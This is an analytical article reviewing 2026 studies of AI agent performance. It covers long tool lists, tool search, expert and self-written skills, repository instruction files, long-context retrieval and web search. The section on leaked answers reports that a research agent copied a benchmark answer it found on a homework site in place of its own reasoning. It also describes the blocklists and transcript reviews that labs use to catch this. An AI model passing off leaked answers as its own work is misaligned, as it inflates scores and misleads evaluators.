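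LangChain's *Benchmarking Single Agent Performance* (2025) is an older experiment, now mainly of historical interest. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, gave an email assistant more and more areas of responsibility, each with its own tools and instructions. With seven areas, GPT-4o passed only 2% of its runs on calendar tasks, while OpenAI's o1 stayed close to its starting score of 71%. Scores on customer-support tasks that needed three or more tool calls initially fell faster than scores on shorter ones, as one would expect if errors compound. But these two groups contained only 30 tasks in total, and LangChain added instructions along with the tools, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

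### Do frontier models cope with long lists?

Independent tests from 2026 only partly support the claim that better models no longer have this problem. GPT-4o did have the smallest losses in Kate and colleagues' test, and Microsoft expects long tool lists to matter less with each generation of models.

Gillespie and Perry's results count against it. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with a higher score than GPT-5.4 but lost 20 points as the catalog grew, while GPT-5.4 lost 16. However, their test scores only one choice per request, and an agent at work could notice a poor choice and try another tool.

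*EarthVerse* (Cui, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on complete investigations of natural disasters, which required finding the relevant files, running calculations and explaining what happened. Six general tools, including one for running Python code, were enough for every task. The researchers then added specialist tools in stages, up to 170. The extra tools made no new tasks possible, so $N$ in the formula for gains and losses was zero.

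GPT-5.5 scored 65.0 with six tools, 60.0 with 20, 63.5 with 100 and 55.2 with all 170. Cui and colleagues suggest that the specialist tools gave the agent several ways to obtain similar quantities, with different assumptions about units or averaging, and that it sometimes combined results that were not comparable. But the scores do not fall steadily, and the researchers give no margin of error for the ten-point drop. Other differences of about eight points in the paper have margins of error that include zero, so chance may account for much of the drop.

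*TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) found that shortening the tool list helped GPT-5.4 choose the expected tool, but made almost no difference to how often it completed a user's whole request. The full list had 128 deliberately confusable tools for customer service in retail and telecoms. The model chose the expected tool 57.2% of the time with all 128 in view, and 61.9% of the time when software narrowed the list to five at each step, based on what agents had done next in earlier successful runs. When it handled a whole request by itself, it succeeded 58.2% of the time with the full list and 58.3% with a shortlist. That shortlist was longer, at about 30 tools, which may be one reason it didn't help.

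Kher and colleagues' figures are also a reason not to read too much into accuracy per step. The agent made the expected choice 57% of the time, yet it completed 58% of the requests, many of which take several calls. It would have completed far fewer if every unexpected choice had made the request fail, so many of the "wrong" choices were probably harmless or easy to correct.

Results for smaller open models are also mixed. The Qwen model in *Beyond Plain MCP* completed nine of ten tasks with both 42 and 200 tools, but ten tasks are too few to reveal a moderate loss. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) reports that the performance of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B fell clearly as the number of tools grew.

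| Source | Model | What the test scores | Shorter list | Longer list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and Perry | GPT-5.4 | One choice (F1) | 58.2 (51 tools) | 42.1 (584) |
| Gillespie and Perry | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One choice (F1) | 66.3 (51) | 45.9 (584) |
| Kher and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | One choice | 61.9% (5) | 57.2% (128) |
| Kher and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Whole request | 58.3% (about 30) | 58.2% (128) |
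| Cui and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Whole task | 65.0 (6) | 55.2 (170) |
| *Beyond Plain MCP* | Qwen3.8-27B | Whole task | 90% (42) | 90% (200) |
| *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* | Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy per request | 67.7% (15) | 50.8% (120) |

Adding tools most clearly hurts frontier models when requests are vague and tools overlap, in a test that allows no second attempt. The evidence that it hurts them on whole tasks is weak. All of these models are older than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which may do better. Even when a long list doesn't reduce a model's success, the model still has to process it. Using a shortlist cut GPT-5.4's input by 61% per step without changing its success on whole requests.

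### Looking up tools when needed

Tool search keeps most descriptions out of the context until the agent searches for them. In Anthropic's version, the model starts with a search tool, which takes about 500 tokens, and perhaps a few tools it uses constantly. An agent that has found the June invoice and needs to email it would search for a way to send mail. The harness would add the few matching descriptions to the context, and the model would call one of those tools as usual. In an example with more than 50 tools, this reduced the context in use from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700.

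In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, tool search raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. Opus 4.5 had less room to improve because it scored much higher with the full list, but tool search cut both models' errors by similar proportions, 49% for Opus 4 and 42% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or tools. It also reports no scores with a short list, so we can't tell how fully tool search offset the loss in accuracy from a long one.

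Gillespie and Perry used software that compares the meaning of a request with each tool's description and shows the model only the 20 closest matches. With the full set of tools, this raised GPT-5.4's score from 42.1 to 52.5, recovering about 65% of the drop from its score with 51 tools. Sonnet 4.5 recovered about half of its drop. OpenAI's own tool search, in which the model does the searching, raised GPT-5.4's score to 50.3. On 1,435 requests from real users, the 20-tool shortlist added 10 to 17 points across the three models. In Cui and colleagues' test, a similar shortlist of 20 tools raised GPT-5.5's score from 55.2 to 66.4, slightly above its score with six tools, although these differences may again be due to chance.

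Even a perfect search would not recover all of the lost performance. Gillespie and Perry also gave GPT-5.4 shortlists that always contained every suitable tool, and filled the remaining places with random others. Its score still fell from 79.0 to 68.8 as the catalog grew, partly because there were more suitable tools to find.

Actual searches also miss tools. In Gillespie and Perry's test, using a shortlist based on matching keywords gave a score of 32.8, compared with 42.1 for GPT-5.4 with no shortlist. Keyword matching did poorly because workplace tools share so much vocabulary. Searching also gets harder as the library grows. *ToolSearcher* (2026) reports that with a small Qwen model, the F1 score of a simple search fell from 0.496 with 4,000 tools to 0.415 with 8,000.

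When a shortlist omits a tool the agent needs, the effect depends on what the agent can do next. *Beyond Plain MCP* tested a set-up in which the agent received a shortlist and could look further if the right tool was missing. With a catalog of 2,000 tools, the shortlists contained 44% of the tools needed. When the agent could keep looking without limit, it completed four of ten tasks and took 223 seconds on average. When it was limited to one retry over the full catalog and at most two further requests, it completed nine of ten and took 16 seconds.

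Better tool descriptions can reduce the confusion that remains after a search. Ghoshal and colleagues corrected the mistake with the two country tools by adding a short rule to each description saying when to prefer that tool. Guo and colleagues at Intuit trained a model to rewrite descriptions, which reduced the loss of accuracy with more than 150 tools by 29%. Gillespie and Perry, by contrast, gained less than one point when they added examples, tags and fuller descriptions to individual tools. Their test scored only the choice of tool, so it would have missed any improvement in the arguments, which could be much of the benefit. In another internal test at Anthropic, adding sample calls to the descriptions raised accuracy on complex arguments from 72% to 90%.

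Searching for tools also adds a step before the agent can act. Anthropic recommends always keeping the three to five most-used tools loaded. It expects little benefit from tool search when an agent has fewer than ten tools or uses all of them in every session.

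## When does more context help an agent?

A developer can give an agent more context by switching to a model with a longer context window, putting more material into the window, or choosing the material better. Suppose the invoice agent finds nothing because the printing firm bills under its parent company's name. A longer window would let the agent read more of the mailbox at once, and the developer might use the extra material to add the company's accounting manual, but neither would necessarily help. One line from the supplier list would help, because it gives the parent company's name.

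In tests, well-chosen instructions for specialised work have produced large gains, while general guides to a code repository have made no measurable difference to success. Models can also miss facts in a long input well before the context window is full.

### Expert-curated skills

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without skills. Contributors wrote the skills from their own experience or took them from public collections. The tasks came from eight fields, and most would take a specialist one to four hours. Each combination attempted each task three times in each condition, and automatic tests decided whether each attempt passed.

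The researchers rejected skills with task-specific file names, numbers or commands, because a skill that contained the answer would make the comparison meaningless. The task instructions never mentioned a skill. At the start, the agent saw only each skill's name and a short description, and had to decide whether to load the skill's full instructions.

Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. This gain of 16.6 points was about a quarter of the possible improvement. All 18 combinations improved, with gains ranging from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 points for the open model GLM 5.1. Flash Lite also had the lowest score without skills, and a weak model may be unable to carry out a procedure even when it has the instructions.

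The size of the gain also depended on the harness. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, but 11.1 in OpenHands, an open-source harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro also gained more in its developer's harness.

In one task, agents had to identify which river stations were at risk of flooding, using streamflow data from the US Geological Survey. Without a skill, they tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that specified the Survey's standard distribution, the Log-Pearson Type III, and included the function calls for fitting it, they passed 68.5% of the time.

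Gains differed by field:

| Field | Gain in points | Without skills | With skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
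| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

Li and colleagues suggest that models gain least in fields their training already covers well, such as software and mathematics. That is plausible, but some of these fields contain only a few tasks, so their exact ranking is not very reliable.

Skills lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. The losses were small enough that chance could explain some of them. The largest was 7.4 points, or four of the 54 attempts at each task per condition. But the transcripts also suggest real causes. Some skills prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked, and others steered the agent towards software it couldn't debug.

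The 16.6-point average probably overstates how much a typical skill helps with a typical task, because Li and colleagues selected both tasks that benefit from skills and skills of high quality. Contributors had to submit tasks that were much easier with skills, and reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The skills came from the top quarter by quality, averaging 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills. The result is best read as an estimate of how much good instructions help with work that needs them.

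### How much to put in a skill

Tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points and tasks with two or three gained 19.0, but tasks with four or more gained only 10.1. Skills with short and medium-length documentation added 19.0 and 21.5 points, while those with the longest documentation added 0.7.

These figures favour short skills, but they compare different tasks. A task that needs four skills may be harder than one that needs one, and the group with the longest documentation had only five tasks. Li and colleagues also list a sliding context window of 8,000 tokens among their settings, which dropped the oldest turns once the agent exceeded it. A long manual would quickly push the agent's own work out of such a small window, but it might do less harm in one of normal size.

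*SkillJuror* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran a better test, using GPT-5.4 on 82 of the tasks. It kept the task and the knowledge the same and varied only how the skill presented that knowledge. One version of each skill put all the instructions in a single file. The other had a short main file that pointed to supporting files, which the agent could open when it needed them. The pass rate was 29.0% without skills, 42.0% with the single file and 46.1% with the divided version.

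The two versions differed by 4.1 points, with a margin of error of 6.0, so dividing the skill may not have helped at all. But the agent clearly worked differently with the divided version. It opened 3.85 of the skill's files and scripts per attempt instead of 1.18, and returned to them more often while checking and repairing its work. Most of the benefit over having no skill came from the knowledge that both versions contained.

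Skills didn't make this agent more expensive to run, either. An average attempt cost $0.60 without a skill, $0.54 with the single file and $0.61 with the divided version. Because attempts with skills succeeded more often, the cost per successful attempt fell from $2.05 to about $1.30.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

If a short set of instructions helps so much, an agent might also benefit from writing its own. Li and colleagues tested this with three combinations of model and harness. The agent first studied the task and wrote one or more skills without solving it. A fresh session of the same agent then attempted the task with only those skills.

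All three did worse than they had with no skills:

| Model and harness | No skills | Self-written | Expert-curated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The losses were 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points. To find out why, the researchers read a few transcripts, which they picked for the extreme gaps between conditions. In these, agents often never opened the skills. In Codex and Gemini CLI, 10 of the 12 transcripts they checked showed no sign that the agent had noticed the skills.

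Writing the skill could also keep the agent from completing the task. In Claude Code, the skill-writing and task-solving sessions ran within the same trial. On one file-conversion task, the agent produced a correct file while preparing its skill, but saved it only in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task yet. The trial ended before the agent finished writing the skill, and the attempt failed.

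When an agent did use its own skill, it could inherit a confident mistake. One task involved calculating the mass of a scanned object. The self-written skill warned that the coordinates were in millimetres and included a script that converted them. Two later attempts ran the script without question and got a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The expert-curated skill gave the opposite warning. (The test's maintainers later decided to accept the millimetre reading too, so the agent's assumption was not absurd.)

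These explanations don't fully account for the losses in Codex and Gemini CLI. An unopened skill can explain why an agent failed to improve, but it shouldn't make the agent worse. A few attempts are missing from the self-written condition. If Li and colleagues counted them as failures, that would explain about one point of Codex's loss and three points of Gemini CLI's.

A newer experiment found a much smaller loss. In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on 83 of the tasks. The model passed 45.5% of attempts without a skill, 42.9% with skills it had written itself, and 56.4% with human-curated skills.

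Tao and colleagues then let an agent test and revise its skills. The agent tried a draft on the task, read the transcript to see what had gone wrong, and wrote up to four revisions, which a separate reviewer checked. The pass rate with the resulting skills was 60.7%, slightly higher than with the human-curated ones. This suggests that the self-written skills were weak mainly because nobody had tested them. For example, a trial run would probably have exposed the mistaken conversion, because the answer would have failed the check.

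Such testing used 8.7 million input tokens on average to refine one skill, so it makes sense mainly for a task that will recur many times. It also needs a reliable automatic score, which much office work lacks.

### Instruction files for code repositories

Many software projects now include a file of instructions for coding agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. It typically describes how the repository is organised, how to run the tests and which conventions to follow. Some harnesses can write this file automatically.

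*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents with and without these files. The tests used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a well-known set of problems from popular Python projects, and 138 new tasks from 12 less familiar Python repositories whose developers had written their own files.

With files written by a model, the average success rate fell by 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite and 2% on the new tasks, but these differences were not statistically significant. The cost rose by 20% and 23% respectively, which was significant.

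Developer-written files did somewhat better, raising success by 2.4% on average, but a difference at least that large would arise about 21% of the time if the files had no effect. Taken at face value, that implies a margin of error of roughly four points. Developer-written files may therefore help a little, but they seem unlikely to add as much on average as the 11.6 points that skills added in software engineering.

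The agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned a package manager called uv, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests, searched more and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. None of this made them noticeably more likely to solve the problem.

Overviews of the repository didn't help agents find the right code. Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps an agent took before it first opened or changed a file that the developers had edited in their fix. The instruction files didn't meaningfully reduce that number. For GPT-5.1 mini they increased it, because the agent spent steps looking for the instruction file and rereading it, even though the text was already in its context.

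Teams may also use these files to make an agent follow their naming rules or avoid a certain library, and a solution that ignores those instructions can still pass the tests. The results also come only from Python, which models handle well. A file might help more with an obscure language or an unusual set of tools.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared three conditions in a smaller experiment from July: no instruction file, the full file in context from the start, and a set of reference pages that agents could choose to consult. Two agents attempted up to 17 tasks from three Python repositories, for 288 scored runs in total.

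| Agent | No file | Full file | Reference pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

The differences are small and point in different directions. Khatri estimates that any effect on success is below 10 points for Claude and 15 for Codex, but he calls these limits descriptive. They deserve caution because, in his simulations, an experiment with 17 tasks and three attempts at each had only a 13% chance of detecting a true effect of 15 points and a 57% chance of detecting one of 30 points. Detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take roughly 120 to 200 tasks. On its own, this experiment can't rule out a benefit as large as the average gain in SkillsBench.

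Khatri examined attempts that had failed only a few tests, since these seemed most likely to succeed with one more piece of information. In one, the agent was supposed to refresh a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, the agent built the required optimisation but introduced a bug. No fact about the repository would obviously have prevented either mistake.

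### Why skills help more than repository guides

The simplest explanation is that an agent can discover most of what a repository guide contains by listing the folders, reading the existing code and looking up the test command. At best, a guide saves it some searching, which models do quickly. By contrast, nothing in the flood data indicated that the Log-Pearson Type III distribution was the expected choice.

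The model had probably encountered that distribution in training. If so, the skill helped by identifying it as the right method and showing how to apply it. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that skill authors should focus on details an agent can't infer, such as a required file format or a quirk in a data source. Some of these details matter because the automatic test checks for them, which may inflate the gain. But professional work also has expected methods and formats, and an accountant or regulator may reject work that ignores them.

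The guide in one of Khatri's repositories also contained a fact of this kind, a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, Claude ran the full set 3.67 times per attempt. With the guide in its context, Claude ran it 2.44 times, and each attempt took about 23% less time. The warning didn't help Claude solve more problems, and the evidence is weak because the comparison covers only five tasks. Still, an agent can otherwise learn a fact like the length of the tests only by wasting time.

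Differences in method also explain some of the gap. SkillsBench excluded tasks that skills didn't help with, while the studies of instruction files chose tasks whether or not a file would help. Gloaguen and colleagues also had a model rewrite each of their new tasks as a detailed, precise specification, which left less for a file to add.

An agent chooses when to open a skill, whereas an instruction file is always in its context, but this difference seems to matter less. Khatri's agents did no better when they could consult reference pages on demand, even though for two of the three repositories those pages held at least ten times as much text as the original file.

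A developer can apply this distinction before writing anything. If a competent newcomer could learn a fact by looking around for a minute, the agent probably can too. The facts worth including are those a newcomer would have to ask a colleague about, such as the parent company's name on the printing firm's invoices.

### Finding facts in a long input

A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it will accept, such as one million tokens. Researchers test how well a model uses that text by planting facts in a long input and asking questions that depend on them. In the easiest version, they hide one unusual sentence in unrelated text. A model can often find it because nothing else looks similar.

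MRCR, a test from OpenAI, is harder. The input is a long conversation in which a user asks for many short pieces of writing, and some of the requests are identical. For example, the user might ask eight times for a poem about the same animal, and the model then has to reproduce the sixth poem. Searching for the animal's name would turn up all eight, so the model has to tell the poems apart and keep track of their order.

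GraphWalks, another OpenAI test, fills the input with a list of links between points that have random-looking names. The model might have to report which points can be reached from a given start in a certain number of steps. To answer, it has to follow each link to find the next and combine facts from all over the list.

A model's accuracy can fall before its context window is full because longer inputs usually contain more material that resembles the right answer. A model can easily find one invoice among ten, but a set of 10,000 may include dozens from the same firm with similar dates and amounts. Even if the whole set fits in the window, the model has more chances to pick the wrong invoice.

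Small error rates also compound across facts, as they do across the steps of a long task. If a model finds each fact 95% of the time and its misses are independent, it will find all eight facts it needs only 66% of the time. If it finds each fact 90% of the time, it will find all eight only 43% of the time.

The position of information in the context also matters, as it did with long lists of tools. Khatri cites earlier research that found models use long inputs unevenly and often neglect material in the middle.

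So adding material to the context window can make an agent less likely to use what is already there. For example, an agent could miss the line about the parent company if it were on page 300 of an accounting manual, but would be unlikely to miss it in a one-page list.

### Did a newer model get worse at using long inputs?

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April, scored far below its predecessor on the version of MRCR with eight identical requests. The scores for both Claude models come from All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary of Anthropic's report on the model. The GPT-5.4 score at the shorter length comes from thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 2*.

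| Model | 256,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | 32.2% |

These are second-hand reports of Anthropic's results, but a blog post titled *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* lists the same four Claude scores. Opus 4.7 accepts up to one million tokens, so its context window was only a quarter full when it failed about 40% of this test.

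Opus 4.7 may have scored lower because it had less opportunity to reason, rather than because it is worse at reading long inputs. According to the blog post, Anthropic attributes the older model's advantage to a mode that allowed up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning before the answer. thezvi also understands that Opus 4.6 relied on a very large reasoning budget that Opus 4.7 doesn't support. With that many tokens, a model could write down each matching poem as it found it and count them, which would make the task much easier.

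The two models also divide text into tokens differently. According to All Things How, the same text may take up to 35% more tokens in Opus 4.7. If Anthropic used identical conversations for both, the newer model had a longer input. Running both models on the same text with the same amount of reasoning would show whether the underlying ability had declined. The published scores support only the narrower conclusion that users who upgraded got a model that did worse on this task in the settings available to them.

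The same model can also appear better or worse at using long inputs depending on the test. On GraphWalks, Opus 4.7 scored 58.6% at following links through inputs of 256,000 to one million tokens, according to thezvi. A developer therefore needs a test that resembles the intended work.

Opus 4.7 was nevertheless better than Opus 4.6 at many agent tasks. It scored 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, compared with 53.4% for Opus 4.6. An agent working on code rarely has to hold the whole repository in its context, because it can search for the relevant files and open a few at a time. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* reports that the model makes better use of notes it saves to files, and so needs less context at the start of a new task. Starting a fresh run with a short context also keeps the input manageable.

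Anthropic had followed Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 by July, and it says Opus 5 is better at long-running knowledge work. That improvement could come from better searching and note-taking or from better use of a full context window, so it doesn't show whether the decline on MRCR has been reversed. A developer who plans to fill the window should test the model at that length, and again after each upgrade.

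## What does internet access add, and how much of the gain is real?

Web search adds roughly 30 to 60 points to a model's score on questions about obscure facts. Part of this gain can be spurious, because an agent may find the test's answers online. In comparisons where this can be estimated, leaked answers account for less than a fifth of the gain. Headline scores also overstate what search contributes, because models answer many of the questions from memory.

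### Reading the web and acting on it

A developer who writes a skill or an instruction file has to decide in advance what the agent will need. With internet access, the agent can look for missing material itself. It can read current facts or the documentation for the exact version of a program it is using, and install software packages that give it new tools mid-task. If the invoice agent finds nothing under the printing firm's name, it can look up the firm's owner in a public company register.

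A connection also lets an agent act on outside services, if it has the necessary accounts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for that model, lists filling in online forms and updating customer records among its uses, alongside online research. (A later section covers the risks of both reading and acting.)

An agent without an internet connection cannot attempt tasks that require acting online. Comparing it with a connected agent is therefore uninformative, as it is for other tasks that require acting on a system. Testers also tend to avoid the live internet. WebArena, a test of multi-step tasks in online shops and office tools, uses websites that the testers host themselves. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 68.0% of these tasks on average, and 74.0% at least once in five attempts. Repeating an attempt does little harm on such a site, but in a real shop a failed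 attempt may leave an unwanted order. Tests of reading allow a cleaner comparison, because a model without a connection can still try to answer from memory.

### Finding obscure facts

BrowseComp, a benchmark from April 2025, has 1,266 questions whose answers are short but hard to find. A question in this style might ask for a novel whose author trained as a vet and whose translator once won a chess tournament. No single page links the clues, so the agent has to think of candidates, look each one up and discard those that don't fit.

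The questions are hard for people too. In *LiveBrowseComp*, Fan and colleagues (2026) recruited people to write a similar test and gave each of them ten of these questions. Recruits had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, and they qualified if they solved two of the ten.

Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, a list of results from November 2025, gives 51.5% for Deep Research, an OpenAI system built for online research. The newest scores in OpenAI's table are 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. Steel.dev, which ranks published results, lists a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with four agents at 92.2%.

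All of these systems could search the web, so the 40-point rise must come mostly from better models, better harnesses and larger budgets. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 20 points higher than Opus 4.5 when both used the same number of tokens on average. Training for search can also make up for a model's smaller size. Steel.dev lists AREX-2, a 27-billion-parameter model that its developer fine-tuned for research, at 84.0%, about level with the much larger Claude Opus 4.8. The search service also makes some difference. OpenRouter, which sells access to many models, tested four search providers and got its best result, 89.0%, using Claude Opus 5 with one of them.

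Internet access therefore helps a model less if it searches badly. Fan and colleagues studied how searches go wrong, using a version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of documents and a record of which ones supported each answer. After a failed search, agents often just reworded the query. When they retrieved a supporting document, the evidence appeared in their reasoning or answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. That figure may overstate the problem a little, since an agent has no reason to mention a document that repeats what it already knows, but it suggests that many agents find the right page and fail to use it.

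A high score on BrowseComp doesn't show how much internet access contributed, either. Fan and colleagues also ran the models without any tools, and counted a question as solved if one of four attempts was right. MiniMax M2.5, an open model, solved 44.5% from memory and gained 28.5 points from search. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20.4% from memory and gained 49.4 points. Their scores with search were therefore close, at about 73% and 70%.

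### When the answers are online

People who publish a test usually put its questions on the web, and others copy them to forums, homework sites and research papers. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three degrees of leakage. In the mildest, a page belonging to the test appears in the search results but the agent hasn't opened it. In the second, the agent opens a page that contains the question, or the article it came from, but not the answer. In the worst, the page contains both the question and its answer. In one run, Tongyi DeepResearch, an open research agent from Alibaba, found the answer to a medical question on the homework site Chegg. It abandoned its own reasoning and gave the page's answer instead.

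For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic tries to keep the agent away from such pages by blocking any web address that contains a phrase from a list. The list for Claude Opus 4.6 covered several homework sites, the exam's paper, individual posts that discuss its questions, and all of Hugging Face, where many tests are available to download. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read every transcript and flagged those in which the agent might have found an answer anyway. Anthropic checked the flagged transcripts by hand and regraded confirmed cases as wrong.

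A blocklist can't stop copies of the test at unlisted addresses, and a reviewer can miss a leak. After Anthropic improved its detection, it found three more leaked answers and lowered Opus 4.6's score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0%, which reduced the gain from tools from 13.1 points to 13.0. This correction covers only the leaks that the first review missed, so the gain without any defences could have been considerably larger. Blocking a whole site can also keep the agent from useful pages, which would make the measured gain slightly too small.

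The improved detection also flagged 11 of the 1,266 BrowseComp answers from a version of Opus 4.6 that used several agents. Anthropic blocked the leaking sources and reran those questions. Opus 4.6 still answered eight of the 11 correctly, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also reran 11 questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which still answered five correctly, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

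Rerunning the questions is fairer than marking every leaked answer wrong, because an agent that found a leak might have solved the question without it. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered Opus 4.6's score by 0.87 points instead of 0.24. The two models solved only 13 of the 22 questions on the second try, well below their usual success rate, so these questions were probably harder than average. Perhaps agents search longer on hard questions, which gives them more chances to find leaked material.

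### How much of the gain is leakage?

Wang and colleagues ran Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions with and without web search, and counted the questions for which it opened a page containing the answer. The last column of this table, calculated from their counts, gives the score with search after excluding those questions.

| Test | Search off | Search on | Questions with a leaked answer | Search on, leaks excluded |
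|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 24.3% | about 85% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.4% | 40.6% | 0.9% | 40.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (149 questions) | 15.4% | 24.8% | 2.0% | 23.3% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0% | 75.8% |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 92.0% | 94.9% | 7.7% | 94.6% |
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.7% | 91.1% |

On each test, more than 80% of the gain remains. This estimate assumes that the leaked questions were about as hard as the others, because the scores with search off include both. The assumption hardly matters for MedXpertQA. The agent answered 17 leaked questions correctly, and even if it would otherwise have missed them all, its 12.2-point gain would shrink by only 0.7 points. The estimate for MedMCQA is much less certain, because the agent found answers to almost a quarter of the questions.

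Some leaks also went undetected. Wang and colleagues used a language model to judge whether a page gave away the answer. On the one test where they could compare its judgments with a full set of human labels, it found 83.3% of the leaks and raised no false alarms.

Wang and colleagues say that leakage inflates scores by up to 4%, citing Humanity's Last Exam, but the agent found leaked answers to only three of the 149 questions there, which can account for at most two points. The 4% matches the gap between the agent's overall score on that exam, 24.8%, and its 20.8% on questions where no suspicious web address appeared in the search results. A suspicious address doesn't mean that the agent read an answer, though, and on MedQA and MedMCQA it did worse on questions where one appeared.

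Finding many leaked answers doesn't necessarily raise a score by much. On 100 questions from MedQA, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer 60% of the time. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have added more than about two points. Leaks would inflate the score more on a test where the model knew less to begin with.

What counts as a leak can also be unclear. Valyu Deep Research, a commercial agent that seems to search selected sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers on MedQA. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from abstracts in that database, its leakage rate was 78%. A research agent should find the paper that answers a question, but this result is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a question that no paper has answered.

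Leakage also varies with the task. In *Agent2World* (2025), agents write programs that simulate an environment, with help from a web-searching agent. The paper reports no overlap between the retrieved pages and the reference programs in any of 50 cases, but its check looked for identical runs of ten words or symbols, so it would have missed a rewritten solution.

### False, outdated and conflicting pages

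Even without leaks, a search can lower an agent's accuracy by returning bad information. An undated page may give a price that changed last year. Agreement between pages can also mislead. If three pages each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong 0.1% of the time. If two of them copied the third, all three will be wrong 10% of the time, and an agent that simply counts pages will be much too confident.

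Fan and colleagues tested what happens when a search finds nothing useful. They removed every document that supported the right answer from their library, leaving irrelevant documents and others that looked relevant but gave no support. On average, six models solved 26.1% of the questions without search and 6.2% when searching this library. MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, a news report on the study, concludes that searching pulls agents away from correct answers when they find no confirmation. That may be right, but an agent also scores zero if it declines to answer for lack of evidence, which many users would prefer to a guess. The scores don't show which happened. Either way, unlike the ideal decision-maker in Good's theorem, these agents didn't treat the search results as information they could ignore.

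An agent can also draw a wrong answer from a correct page. Some websites list a multiple-choice question's options in a different order from the test, so the letter they mark as correct is wrong on the test. Wang and colleagues found that this could mislead the agent at first, though it sometimes corrected itself after another turn or two. Partial information may also lower accuracy. The agent scored 61.7% on the 115 MedMCQA questions where it found the question's text but no answer, compared with 87.3% overall, though those questions may just have been harder.

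None of these results measures how often current agents repeat false or outdated claims from ordinary web pages. To measure this, a tester could take questions that an agent answers correctly, change the relevant fact on one of the pages it retrieves, and count how often its answer changes. Changing more of the pages would show how the agent handles conflicting sources. The closest figures come from Żywot and colleagues, who measured losses of up to 6.5 points when they gave small models web search and other tools, but frontier models may be better at rejecting a bad page.

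### What remains on new questions

To limit how much agents could rely on memory, Fan and colleagues had people write 335 new questions, each depending on a fact published in the previous 90 days. The facts came from sources such as earthquake records, sports results and notices of software vulnerabilities, and widely covered events were left out. Every model scored below 2% without search. With search, the models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, though both tests took people similar effort.

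That drop is roughly as large as the share of BrowseComp that models could answer from memory. On new questions, search may therefore add about as much as the paired comparisons on BrowseComp suggest, while the headline scores of around 90% overstate what agents can find. This is a rough inference from ranges across several models, and the newest models may do better. The questions also date from May or earlier, and Claude Opus 5's training data runs to May, so that model may be able to answer some of them from memory.

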